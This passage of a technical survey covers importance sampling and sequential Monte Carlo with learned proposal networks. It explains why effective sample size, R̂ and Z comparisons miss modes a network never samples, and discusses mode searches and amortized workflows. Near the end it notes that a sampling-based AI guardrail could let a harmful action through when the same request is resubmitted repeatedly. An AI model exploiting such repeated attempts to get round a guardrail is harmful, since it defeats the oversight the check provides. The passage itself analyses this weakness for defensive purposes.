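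### A network that learns how to adapt its proposal

Two systems from 2026 use learning in different ways, and both are described in enough detail to separate the network's contribution from the correction's. *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) improves the proposal instead of moving particles through intermediate targets. The proposal is an equally weighted mixture of bell curves. In each round, a program draws samples from the mixture and weights them. A small network then uses the samples, their weights and the slope of the log score to shift and rescale the curves. After 15 adjustments, the program draws and weights a final set of samples, then combines the weighted samples from all 16 rounds.

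The network trains on many targets from the same family. It doesn't receive the parameters of a new target, so it has to infer the relevant information from the draws. The weights use the exact density of the mixture, so the estimates remain consistent under the usual conditions even if the network adapts badly.

One family consisted of funnels, in which the first unknown sets the width of all the others. With 50 unknowns, the learned method's average efficiency on 256 new targets was 13%, compared with at most 0.06% for three methods with fixed adaptation rules. Its average error in log Z was 0.29, compared with at least 18.6 for the others. All the methods used the same amount of computation, about 41,600 score evaluations per target, counting each gradient as one extra evaluation. The learned method's 20,000 draws were equivalent to about 2,650 equally weighted draws on average, but only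 about 40 at the 5th percentile.

It did worse on banana-shaped targets with 50 unknowns. It was again the most accurate of the four at estimating Z, but its estimate of log Z was off by 5.2 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 180 in Z. Its 20,000 draws were worth about eight equally weighted ones.

Carter and colleagues also compared fresh draws from the final proposal with draws resampled by weight from the last round. The table gives the distance of each set from the target. This distance measures how far probability would have to move along a given direction to make the two distributions match, averaged over many directions.

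| Target | Unknowns | Fresh draws | Resampled by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel | 5 | 0.466 | 0.592 |
| Funnel | 50 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
| Banana | 50 | 1.196 | 1.482 |
| Five bell curves | 2 | 0.675 | 0.462 |
| Five bell curves | 5 | 0.718 | 0.503 |

For the funnels and bananas, most of the accuracy came from the learned proposal. Resampling made the draws slightly better in one case and worse in the others, probably because it copied a few heavy draws many times. Some of the difference is noise, since even exact draws scored 0.445 and 0.521 on the smaller funnel. For the mixtures of five bell curves, the correction reduced the distance by about 30%. The weights probably improved the proportions of the separate curves. With two unknowns, one of the three fixed-rule methods scored 0.390 for fresh draws, clearly better than the learned method, and the other two did worse. With five unknowns,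 a different fixed-rule method did slightly better than the learned one, at 0.714, and the other two did much worse.

The training objective may have limited the learned method's performance on these mixtures, because it averages the reverse divergence over the rounds, and minimizing that divergence can neglect modes. Carter and colleagues tried estimating the forward divergence from weighted draws instead, but training became unstable. On funnels with 25 unknowns, the error in log Z rose from 0.27 to 4.50. Training on the forward divergence with exact target samples gave an error of 0.21, but such samples aren't normally available.

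### A network that trains on its own corrected samples

Nguyen and colleagues start with an ordinary SMC run from a fixed reference distribution, usually a bell curve. This run sets the values of b and fills a store of samples for each one. They train a single diffusion network, which takes b as an input, on all the stores. In each training round, the network generates new samples for every intermediate target except the starting one. The program reweights these samples with the path weights described earlier, copies them, and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log score. It then reweights the results for the next target and adds them to that target's store.

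After training, samples can come from the network alone, the network with reweighting, or the final store. The next table compares these three sources with the initial SMC run by their error in the distribution of a sample's energy. A higher energy means a lower score relative to the reference distribution.

| Problem | Initial SMC | Network alone | Network, reweighted | Final store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
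| Mixture, 16 unknowns | 0.61 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Mixture, 50 unknowns | 3.93 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Four interacting bodies | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cluster of 13 atoms | 0.23 | over 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Alanine dipeptide (small molecule) | | 3.86 | 1.43 | 0.26 |

The network alone did worse on energy than the initial SMC run in all four problems where both figures are available, so the improvement comes from the correction. The atom cluster is an extreme case. The network got the distances between atoms nearly right, but atoms that are even slightly too close repel each other very strongly. Reweighting removes samples that contain such atoms because those samples have scores close to zero.

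Reweighting doesn't improve every result. For alanine dipeptide, it raised the error in the molecule's main angles from 0.22 to 0.76, with large differences between training runs. When a few paths carry most of the weight, copying leaves only a few distinct shapes. In the atom cluster, increasing the number of moves from 20 to 2,000 helped with this problem, reducing the energy error of the stored samples from 2.31 to 0.27.

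Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on the four-body problem with parts removed. When they didn't reweight the network's proposals, both typical distances between the bodies still appeared, but in the wrong proportions, and the moves didn't correct this. When they left out the moves, the stores filled with repeated copies of a few arrangements. The weights therefore adjusted the proportions of distant regions, while the moves supplied variety within each region.

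The most demanding comparison gave plain SMC as many energy evaluations as all of training. On the 16-unknown mixture, plain SMC's energy error was 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the final store. On the 50-unknown mixture, the store's errors were roughly half of SMC's. Results were mixed on the four-body problem, and plain SMC was slightly better on the atom cluster, at 0.26 compared with 0.32. Training for the cluster took about nine hours and nine billion energy evaluations, so it is worthwhile only if someone will use the network repeatedly.

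### Explanations that never enter the population

Copying particles can't create an explanation that none of them represents. Only the moves can find new explanations, and they usually change a particle only slightly. Annealing is meant to help by making the early targets easier to move across, but when the path starts from q, those targets also give little or no probability to the explanations q misses.

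Suppose the network covers only the right-hand peak in the earlier example with equal peaks at −4 and 4. The left half of the line then holds about 0.02% of the intermediate target at b = 0.5 and about 5% at b = 0.9, and it reaches 50% only at b = 1. The missing peak therefore appears near the end, when the region between the peaks is already hard to cross.

In practice the program would probably skip these intermediate targets. Nearly every draw from the right-hand peak has the same weight, so the rule for choosing b′ would set it to 1 immediately. Setting a minimum number of stages would prevent this, but wouldn't help much in finding the other peak.

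Starting from the prior avoids this gap. If the prior is a bell curve centred at 0, each peak holds half the probability in every intermediate target, and particles can settle into both peaks while the target is still broad. The disadvantage is that this takes more stages. At 61% efficiency, the example with 1,000 unknowns would take about 145 stages starting from a prior with variance 100, compared with six starting from the network's distribution, which has variance 1.21.

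SMC can lose a mode partway through even when it starts from a broad distribution. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 50 unknowns and two equally probable modes, one centred on the reference distribution and one further away. The far mode's share of the probability fell to 0.012% near b = 0.2 before rising to 50%. They ran SMC 100 times with each population size, giving smaller populations more moves to keep the total number of energy evaluations the same.

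| Particles | Moves per stage | Runs that kept the far mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 97 | 36% |
| 80,000 | 10 | 85% |

At the narrowest point, a population of 80,000 particles would have about ten in the far mode on average, while a population of 1,000 would have only 0.12. Extra moves didn't make up for a small population. In one training run chosen as an illustration, the larger population kept the far mode but gave it a share of only 0.23, and training then raised that share to 0.49. The smaller population lost the far mode, and training never recovered it.

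Repeated copying also reduces the number of distinct ancestors. With 1,000 particles and copying at 61% efficiency, about 170 of the original draws still have descendants after six stages and about eight after 145, by a rough calculation. This does little harm if the moves can reach the whole posterior. If they can't cross between two equal modes, the share of particles in each mode drifts at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 after six stages and 0.23 after 145. Using a less random copying method or more particles reduces this drift.

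A possible compromise is to start from a mixture of the network and the prior, as in defensive importance sampling. The path stays fairly short where the network is accurate, and the prior supplies some particles elsewhere. But some of those particles must land close enough to a mode the network missed for the moves to reach it, which becomes unlikely when the mode occupies a tiny part of a space with many unknowns. A separate run that starts entirely from the prior takes longer, but its particles don't depend on the network, so it can be used to check the network's coverage.

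## When the checks look healthy and the answer is wrong

The effective sample size, the fitted tail and the largest share are all calculated from explanations the network has drawn. An explanation that is never drawn has no weight, so its absence doesn't affect these checks. The sample can miss an important region because the network gives that region no probability, or so little that the sample is too small to reach it.

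### Four explanations, one of them missing

In the four-explanation example, proposition A holds under explanations 1 and 3 and has a true probability of 0.76. Suppose training has gone wrong and the network never draws explanation 1, the most probable of the four.

| Explanation | A holds? | Score g | Posterior p | Network q | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | never drawn |
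| 2 | No | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | No | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The network already has the right proportions among the three explanations it draws, so every draw has a weight of 0.2 and reweighting changes nothing. The effective sample size equals the number of draws, which is the best possible value. The estimate of Z is 0.20 instead of 0.50, with a stated error of zero, and the corrected probability of A settles at 0.40. With 10,000 draws, the usual standard error for that probability is 0.005, so the true answer is more than 70 standard errors away.

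Real networks rarely output an exact zero. Suppose the network gives explanation 1 a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest among the others in the same proportions as before. Coverage now holds, so the corrected answer converges to 0.76 as the number of samples grows. Explanation 1 has a weight of 300, and the others still have weights of about 0.2. The next table shows some possible samples, assuming that the other three explanations appear in their expected proportions.

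| Draws | Draws of explanation 1 | Chance | Estimate of Z | Corrected probability of A | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 9% | 3.20 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | about 100 | typical | 0.50 | 0.76 | about 280 |

With 100 draws, the sample misses explanation 1 about nine times out of ten, and the checks then look as good as they did when its probability was zero. If one draw lands on it, the effective sample size falls to about 1. With 1,000 draws, the sample that gives exactly the right answer has an effective sample size of 2.8, while the sample that is wrong by 0.36 has the maximum effective sample size. More draws can therefore make this check look much worse just as the answer starts to improve.

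This makes it risky to dismiss a low effective sample size as bad luck. Suppose someone takes 100 draws, gets a very low effective sample size, and repeats the run with new random numbers. The second run has a 90% chance of passing the check and giving the wrong answer. Combining the two runs would keep the heavy draw, which is the only evidence in either sample that explanation 1 matters.

### The same failure in trained networks

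Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured this failure with 16 unknowns. The target was a mixture of eight bell curves. The sampler reproduced one of them exactly and missed the other seven, which held about 87% of the probability. The sample efficiency was still 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996 in three runs. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its main argument about effective sample size is short algebra that is easy to check.

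Xu also trained normalizing flows on the same kind of target using the reverse divergence, which tends to miss modes. The flows concentrated on two of the eight curves and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. Their efficiencies were still 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965, far above DINGO's median of about 0.11 on real gravitational-wave events. Efficiency can't be used to rank these networks by coverage, because it measures only how well each network matches the posterior where it samples.

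The reason is simple. Let S be the region that the network covers and ω the share of the posterior inside it. If the network matches the posterior perfectly within S, then q(z) = p(z)/ω there, and every weight is

g(z)/q(z) = Z p(z) / [p(z)/ω] = Zω

The missing mass multiplies every weight by the same factor. This factor cancels in the formula for effective sample size, whether ω is 0.99 or 0.01.

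Xu extends the result to a network that is only approximately right within S. If all its log probabilities there are within δ of the correct values, the weights lie between Zω·exp(−δ) and Zω·exp(δ), and the limiting efficiency is at least exp(−4δ). For δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.67. A sharper standard inequality gives 1/cosh²(δ), which is 0.99 for the same δ. Neither bound depends on ω, so a network that is accurate to within about 10% on a small part of the posterior will always have a high limiting efficiency.

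### What the estimate of Z leaves out

The mean weight in this situation converges to Zω, the normalizing constant times the share of the posterior that the network covers. In the example where the network never draws explanation 1, this is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If someone knew Z from another source, they could calculate the missing mass:

missing mass = 1 − Ẑ/Z = 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60

This comparison detects only regions the network never enters. A network can also sample every mode but in the wrong proportions. The original network in the four-explanation example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, gave explanations 1 and 3 a total of 0.26 too little probability. Its mean weight was still exactly 0.50, because the estimate of Z is unbiased for any network that covers the whole posterior. Comparing it with the true Z would therefore show no problem with any number of draws.

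Xu tested this with artificial samplers whose errors were known exactly. Some sampled every mode but in the wrong proportions, and others also left out the least probable quarter of the modes. The table gives results for the mixture of eight bell curves and for Many-Well, a target with 32 modes. The last column compares the sampler's estimate of Z with the exact value.

| Target | Mass in modes never entered | Mass misplaced among the other modes | Efficiency | Missing mass from comparing Z |
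|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bell curves | 0 | 0.235 | 0.498 | −0.004 |
| Eight bell curves | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Eight bell curves | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.104 |
| Many-Well | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Many-Well | 0 | 0.540 | 0.013 | −0.037 |

Efficiency fell when the proportions were wrong but stayed at 1 when the only error was missing modes. The comparison of Z revealed the missing modes but not the wrong proportions.

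Missing modes are the serious problem for anyone who plans to reweight, because reweighting can't restore a mode that has no draws. Wrong proportions make the weights differ between modes, which lowers the efficiency, but reweighting corrects them. Both errors matter to someone who uses the network's samples without weights.

Xu found both errors in samplers based on controlled stochastic differential equations. One sampler entered only one of Many-Well's 32 modes and missed 57% of the probability. Another, with the same design but a different setting for limiting gradients, entered all 32 modes but misplaced 56% of the probability. The path weights described earlier would provide an effective sample size and an estimate of Z for such samplers, so Xu's claim that weights are undefined for them because they have no usable density is too strong. However, the path weights would have revealed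 only the second sampler's error.

Whether a mode counts as missing or badly undersampled also depends on the number of draws. Xu used 40,000 draws to decide which modes a sampler had entered. If the sampler gives a mode a probability of one in 100,000, there is a 67% chance that none of those draws will land there. In theory the weights can correct this error, but the mode is missing from a sample that has no draws there.

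### Too few draws to meet the large weights

Even when a sample contains a dominant weight, the measured efficiency can be far higher than the true efficiency. The effective sample size can't fall below 1, a limit that Elvira and colleagues object to, so the measured efficiency for a sample of n draws is always at least 1/n.

Suppose the network's bell curve has the right width but is six standard deviations away from the posterior. Its limiting efficiency is exp(−36), or about 2 × 10^−16, but 1,000 draws can't give a measured efficiency below 0.001. A million draws would be worth only a few exact ones, not the 1,000 that an efficiency of 0.001 would suggest. Similarly, DINGO's efficiency of 0.001% on the noise burst is the minimum possible with 100,000 draws, so it doesn't show how low the true efficiency was.

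When a result is at this floor, the user can at least see that one draw dominates. If the sample contains none of the heavy draws, the user gets no such warning. If the network gives a region probability ε, the chance that n draws all miss it is about exp(−nε). A sample of 100,000 draws thus has about a 5% chance of missing a region with ε = 0.00003. The missed region could hold any share of the posterior, because this chance depends only on n and ε.

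The problem is particularly awkward for rare events, where people often design a proposal to produce the event more often. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that such a sampler may produce many examples of the event, all with moderate weights, and still greatly underestimate its probability, even though the estimated variance looks reliable.

For example, suppose the target is a standard bell curve and the event is a value beyond 4 in either direction, which has a probability of about 0.000063. A proposal centred on 4 produces values above 4 half the time, but values below −4 only about once in 10^15 draws. With 10,000 draws, the usual estimate with Z known will be about 0.000032, with a stated error of around 2%. This is half the true value, because the sample covers only one of the two ways the event can happen. A guardrail's estimate could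 be too low for the same reason if its proposal generated many examples of one route to a harm and none of another.

Chatterjee and Diaconis add that a user needs to know whether a small estimated variance means the answer is accurate, but published arguments for the variance check prove only the converse, that the estimated variance is small once the sample is large enough for an accurate answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis considered estimating the forward divergence from the draws instead, but expect this to fail in a similar way.

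### Other checks that use the same draws

Running Markov chains with the same network doesn't provide an independent check, because independent Metropolis–Hastings, described earlier, uses the same draws and weights. People often judge such chains with a statistic called R̂, which compares variation between chains with variation within each one. A value close to 1 suggests that the chains have converged. But *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that R̂ can suggest convergence even when the simulation is inaccurate, and that the chance of this isn't negligible.

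In the four-explanation example, suppose the network gives explanation 1 a probability of 0.001, and someone runs four chains of 100 steps each. There is a 67% chance that none of the chains reaches explanation 1. In that case, they all move freely among the other three explanations and give A a probability of about 0.40, and R̂ is close to 1. If one chain does reach explanation 1, it stays there for about 1,500 steps on average, because every other explanation has a much smaller weight. Its estimate then differs from those of the other chains, and R̂ rises. Like the effective sample size, R̂ looks worse when the simulation finds an important explanation.

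When a method adapts a mixture of proposals, several of them can move to the same region, where they produce well-balanced weights but add little to one another. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) introduces the *effective number of proposals*, which combines the total weight of each proposal's draws with a measure of how similar the weighted draws from different proposals are. It can detect duplication that the effective sample size misses. But a low number isn't necessarily a fault, since a posterior with one mode may need only one proposal. And because the number is calculated from the draws, it can't detect a mode that no proposal has reached.

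### Molecules with a missing shape

Researchers have run into these problems when simulating molecules with *Boltzmann generators*, networks that propose shapes of a molecule and then weight each one according to its energy. In *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators*, Rehman, Tan and colleagues (2026) left effective sample size out of their main results, partly because it gives higher scores to networks that concentrate on one stable shape. A network trained to cover every shape will also produce some with very high energies, which get weights close to zero and lower the effective sample size.

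They illustrate this with FALCON, the fast flow mentioned earlier, which several of the same researchers developed. For tri-alanine, a short chain of amino acids, FALCON had a higher effective sample size than their new network. But FALCON's samples clearly lacked a group of shapes that appeared in both a long conventional simulation and the new network's samples.

In a second case, a single network trained on the small molecule alanine dipeptide lost one group of shapes during training. The group was present in the network's samples after 110 passes through the training data but had disappeared after 370. The effective sample size improved over the same period, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop training would have chosen the worse network.

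Rehman and colleagues blame the training data. The people who prepared the dataset had resampled the rarer shapes to increase their share, which left many exact copies. With enough training, the network gave these copies extremely high probabilities, so reweighting almost removed that group of shapes. If this is right, a network has to cover each mode properly, not just produce some samples from it, because samples crowded around a few memorized shapes can all have tiny weights.

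Clipping can hide the problem further. Rehman and colleagues clip the largest 0.2% of the weights, which they call a common precaution against numerical errors in q. In the four-explanation example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 draws is explanation 1, so the corrected answer is exactly right at 0.76. Clipping the two largest weights to the level of the third makes all the weights equal again. The effective sample size rises from 2.8 to 1,000, but the answer falls back to 0.40.

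### Why no search can rule out missing mass

A user who suspects that the network has missed something can look for it by scoring explanations from other sources. Xu proves that no finite number of scores can rule out a missed explanation in general. Suppose a search finds nothing missing, and we then add a bell curve to the target, far enough from every point the search examined that the scores and slopes at those points change by less than the computer's precision. The search would have given the same answer for this new target, even if the added curve held 99% of the probability.

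The hidden curve doesn't have to be very far from the points examined. Suppose there are 16 unknowns, scores are accurate to 10^−12, and the original target has a total score of 1. A curve with standard deviation 1 could then hold 99% of the new total and stay hidden if its centre were about 8.4 units from the nearest point examined. By Xu's formula, any ball with a radius of 31 still has room for such a curve after a billion evaluations.

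The theorem allows the target to have any shape, but a developer who knows more about the target can sometimes limit how much mass could be missing. For instance, the total score of an unexplored region can't exceed its prior probability times the largest possible likelihood. This limit is usually too loose to help when the observations are informative. In practice, outside checks therefore aim to find any missing mass, and a check that finds none is convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough.

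### Searching for modes directly

Xu argues that finding a missing mode should take much less computation than retraining the network to sample it, because one point in the mode and the local shape of the score are enough. The proposed check has four steps.

1. Start an optimizer from many widely scattered points and let each run climb to a peak of the score, using the slope and then the curvature.
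2. Merge duplicate peaks, and estimate the probability around each one from its height and curvature, as if it were a bell curve.
3. Draw samples from the network and assign each to the nearest peak.
4. Add up the amounts by which the network's share of each peak falls short of the estimated share.

The bell-curve approximation can be poor and still give accurate results, because only differences in its error between peaks matter. If it doubles every peak's estimated probability, each peak's share of the total doesn't change.

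Xu compared the check with a tuned sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) estimate of Z on three targets whose exact answers are known. The table reports computation as a percentage of that used to train the network, and error as the average absolute error in the missing mass.

| Target | Search error | SMC error | Search cost | SMC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bell curves | 0.0183 | 0.0154 | 2.7% | 70.5% |
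| Eight bell curves, longer search | 0.0001 | 0.0154 | 10.4% | 70.5% |
| Many-Well | 0.0014 | 0.0080 | 2.7% | 281.7% |
| Many-Well, rotated and stretched | 0.0008 | 0.1108 | 2.7% | 281.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the check is accurate to within 0.001 with 2.7% of the compute used for training. That is roughly true for the two Many-Well targets, but the mixture of bell curves needed the longer search.

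These percentages are also less favourable for amortized inference. Xu's networks each learned a single target, while an inference network spreads its training over many observations. The search would have to be repeated for each observation, and 2.7% of the training time could be far longer than the answer takes to compute. The search also takes longer relative to training as the number of unknowns grows. It rose from 2.7% of training time with 16 unknowns to 18.7% with 128, and Xu expects it to take as long as training at around 700. The method needs slopes and curvatures, so it can't be used for yes-or-no unknowns such as diseases.

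An incomplete search can make the estimate of missing mass too high or too low. In one of Xu's examples, the true missing mass is 0.20, but a search that overlooks one of three modes gives an estimate of 0.37. In another, the search overlooks the same mode that the network misses, and the estimate is 0 when the true value is 0.50.

To guard against this, Xu compares the full search with one that uses a quarter as many starting points. The result passes if the number of peaks and their total probability each grow by less than 10%, and if peaks reached from only one starting point hold less than 5% of the probability. Of 60 test runs, 16 passed, and 15 of those had errors below 0.01. This is encouraging, but Xu chose the limits by judgment and didn't test them on a separate set of problems. Even if the runs were independent, one larger error among 16 passing runs would be consistent with a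 true rate of up to about 30%.

The guard can't detect a mode that is hard to reach from any starting point. If only one start in 1,024 leads to a mode, 1,024 starts have a 37% chance of all missing it. If they do, the smaller search will also have missed it, so the comparison will show no growth. In one of Xu's runs, both searches found the same four of eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

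Xu found no temperature at which the check was both needed and reliable for LJ-13, a cluster of 13 atoms with around 1,500 stable arrangements. Searches from 6,000 starting points always found the lowest-energy arrangement, but only 413 to 446 arrangements in total. At low temperatures, the lowest-energy arrangement has nearly all the probability, so there are no other important modes for a network to miss. At higher temperatures, several arrangements matter, but a search from 500 starting points captured only 3% to 4% of the probability found by the larger search.

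### Comparing with an independent estimate of Z

Another option is to estimate Z with an SMC run that starts from the prior and doesn't use the network. If the network's estimate is clearly lower, the network has probably missed part of the posterior. The comparison takes more computation, but it works for yes-or-no unknowns as well as continuous ones.

Comparing log Z with a reference estimate requires a precise reference. An error of 0.1 nats in log Z corresponds to about 10% of the posterior, so finding a missing 1% requires an error well below 0.01 nats. For the event GW150914, Bilby's estimate of log Z was 0.09 nats higher than DINGO-IS's, with a combined standard error of about 0.10. At two standard errors, the true difference could be as large as 0.29 nats, so this comparison alone can't rule out that DINGO-IS missed as much as 25% of the posterior.

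The errors also tend to hide missing modes, because a sampler that loses a mode underestimates Z, and if both methods underestimate it, the comparison shows nothing missing. Xu first tried a simple annealed sampler without copying, which was off by 4.1 nats and never detected a missing mode. The tuned version in the table above was much better, but on the rotated target its average error was still 0.29 at 70.5% of the training compute and 0.11 at 281.7%.

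An unbiased estimate of Z that can't be negative has at most a 10% chance of being ten or more times the true value, but it can easily be far too low. A reference estimate many times larger than the network's is therefore good evidence that the network has missed some of the probability mass. If the two estimates agree, both methods could have missed the same region.

Xu also tried *parallel tempering*, which runs Markov chains on the target and on flattened versions of it, and occasionally swaps the chains' positions. The share of time the chain on the target spends in each mode gives that mode's probability without an estimate of Z. With enough steps, this matched the true missing mass on Many-Well to four decimal places, but it took about 16 times as much computation as the mode search.

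### Samples from the true posterior

The most direct check uses exact samples from the posterior. Suppose again that the network gives explanation 1 a probability of 0.001. Explanation 1 makes up 60% of the posterior, so five exact samples have a 99% chance of including it. Its weight of 300 would stand out against the 0.2 typical of the network's samples. Finding it with 95% probability by sampling from the network would take about 3,000 draws.

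This works because the number of exact samples needed depends on how much of the posterior is missing, not on how rarely the network samples the missing region. About 300 exact samples give a 95% chance that at least one lands in a region holding 1% of the posterior, even if the network never samples that region.

The average of log w is log Z + KL(p||q) over exact samples and log Z − KL(q||p) over the network's draws. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and leaves the sum of the two divergences, which summarizes the mismatch and is zero only for a perfect network. In the example, the averages are 2.78 and −1.60, a difference of 4.38 nats. The network's draws alone would give an average close to −1.60 whether or not they included explanation 1.

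When a model can simulate data, the explanation in each simulated training pair is an exact sample from the posterior for its observation. A developer can set aside several thousand of these pairs, compute the importance weight of each true explanation, and compare it with the weights of the network's own draws for the same observation.

The test has only one exact sample for each simulated observation and none for the real one, so it measures how often the network misses something on typical simulated data. If the network fails on one observation in 10,000, a test with 10,000 pairs will probably include at most a few such cases, and it will reveal a failure only if the true explanation lies in the region the network missed. The test also can't show how the network behaves on real data unlike anything the model simulates.

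Many targets have no simulator that produces exact samples. Chemists use long molecular simulations instead, but Rehman and colleagues note that their reference simulations for the larger molecules may not have run long enough to visit every group of shapes in the right proportions. Even with good reference samples, a comparison can miss a small mode. On alanine dipeptide, the measured distance between the network's molecular angles and the reference angles kept shrinking while the network lost a mode, because that mode contained too few samples to affect the distance much.

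The same limit applies to estimates of rare failures in language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated a model's failure rate by reweighting samples from a version altered to fail more often. When those samples contained none of the faulty programs that the original model wrote, the estimate was as low as 1.3% of the directly counted failure rate.

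## Spending more computation on doubtful questions

Checks on a network's draws can help a user decide which questions need more computation, although no check can prove that the draws cover the whole posterior. *Test-time compute* is computation spent on a particular question after training. A simple policy is to check the network's answer, reweight the draws if the check raises doubts, and run a slower sampler if reweighting fails.

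### A workflow with three steps

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) turned this policy into a procedure for fitting one model to thousands of data sets. They first test the trained network on simulated data, where the true values are known. For each simulated data set, they rank the true value among the network's draws. If the network is right, every rank is equally likely. A network that ignores the data and returns the prior can also pass this test, so they also compare the network's estimates with the true values.

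Each real data set then goes through up to three steps.

1. The network produces 2,000 draws. A program reduces the data to a few summary numbers and measures how far these lie from the average of 10,000 training simulations, allowing for the spread in each direction. If the distance is below the 95th percentile of the training distances, the user accepts the draws as they are.
2. Otherwise, the program computes importance weights and smooths the largest ones. The user accepts the reweighted draws if the fitted Pareto k is at most 0.7.
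3. If k is higher, the program starts 2,048 Markov chains from the network's draws and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each chain takes 200 warm-up steps and then supplies one draw. The user accepts these draws if a version of R̂ designed for many short chains is below 1.01.

Li and colleagues tried the workflow on four problems. Two used simulated data, one for a model of extreme values, such as flood heights, and one for a regression with yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used real data, from mice judging visual stimuli and from people taking an online test of implicit associations.

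| | Extreme values | Yes-or-no regression | Mouse perception | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Data sets | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,526 | 15,000 |
| Settled by the network alone | 52.3% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Settled by reweighting | 35.7% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Settled by Markov chains | 8.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Not settled | 3.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
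| Total time, with training (minutes) | 15 | 5 | 37 | 659 |
| Estimated time for Markov chains on every data set (minutes) | 85 | 688 | 2,217 | 11,594 |

Over all four problems, the workflow took about half a day instead of an estimated ten days. Most of that time went on a few difficult data sets. In the human decision problem, only 675 of the 15,000 data sets reached the Markov chains, but they accounted for 80% of the time.

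### Weaknesses in the first check

About 89% of the data sets never received importance weights, so the quality of their answers depends on the network and the distance check. That check measures whether the data look unusual, not whether the answer is wrong. In the regression problem, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so with a cutoff at the 95th percentile, the check would have flagged about 5% of them however good or bad the network was. It flagged 4.8%, and most of the flagged answers were good.

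The opposite error, accepting a bad answer, matters more. Li and colleagues checked the draws for up to 100 data sets from each group against long reference runs. The draws accepted at the first step were good for most data sets, though less accurate than the reweighted ones, and some were poor even though the data looked ordinary. A sample of 100 can also miss uncommon failures. If 1% of the accepted answers were badly wrong, the sample would have a 37% chance of including none of them. In the human decision problem, 1% would be about 135 people.

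Li and colleagues recommend reweighting every data set when accuracy is important or the score is quick to compute. Their timings suggest that this would often be practical. If the time grows in proportion to the number of data sets, reweighting all the mouse data would raise the total from 37 minutes to about an hour. For the human decision data, it would raise the total from 11 hours to about 18, compared with 193 hours for running Markov chains on everything. These totals exclude sampling for any additional data sets that fail the reweighting check, which would take about 47 seconds each.

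Even then, a mode that the network never samples could go undetected, because it doesn't show up in the weights. Starting the Markov chains from the same draws makes them less likely to find it. If the modes are far apart, every chain can stay near the ones the network sampled, and R̂ will still look acceptable.

A user could make the fallback less dependent on the network by starting some of the chains from the prior, though this would lengthen the warm-up in some problems. For each problem, Li and colleagues compared starting points on 20 data sets that had failed the reweighting check. Starting from the network's draws shortened the warm-up for the extreme values and the human decisions and made little difference for the regression. For the mouse data, chains started from the network's draws were slower at first than those started at random.

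### Drawing until a check passes

When a check fails, it is natural to draw more samples and check again. For the Markov chain step, Li and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a longer warm-up. This is reasonable, but a rule that stops as soon as a check passes can stop because the sample is missing something important.

In the four-explanation example, suppose again that explanation 1 holds 60% of the posterior but the network gives it a probability of 0.001. A program draws 100 explanations at a time and stops when the effective sample size reaches 100. In about 90% of runs, the first batch doesn't contain explanation 1. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is exactly 100, and the program stops after estimating the probability of proposition A as 0.40 instead of 0.76. In the other 10% of runs, the first batch includes explanation 1 and the effective sample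 size falls to about 1. The program then needs around 36,000 draws to reach its target.

All the extra computation therefore goes to runs that have already found the important explanation. The rule uses about 3,600 draws per run on average. If every run took 3,600 draws instead, only about 3% would miss explanation 1, though many of the answers would still be rough.

A safer policy is to set a minimum number of draws in advance, based on how serious an error would be, and to use the checks only to add more. Draws from any failed batch are also kept. If a trial run is needed to choose the number of draws, the final estimate can use new draws instead of those from the trial, as long as there are at least the minimum number of new ones.

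A guardrail faces the same hazard if someone can submit an action repeatedly. Suppose random variation in the draws lets a harmful action through 10% of the time. In ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Pooling the draws from all attempts at the same action would prevent this, but the guardrail would have to recognize a reworded request as the same action.

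Li and colleagues also mention revising the model when the Markov chains don't converge. Expressing the unknowns differently leaves the posterior unchanged, but changing the model replaces g and therefore changes the posterior. Trying models until the chains converge selects for ease of sampling, which is not evidence that a model describes the data better.

### Averaging over explanations in Scientist AI

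Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They also want to train the system to estimate how reliable its outputs are, so that a guardrail can allow for the uncertainty. Their proposal to generate explanations at question time isn't necessarily a form of importance weighting.

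The difference is clearer in a later paper from researchers at LawZero and other institutions, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability of a statement y in a context x. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can answer in three stages using a second network, the Explainer.

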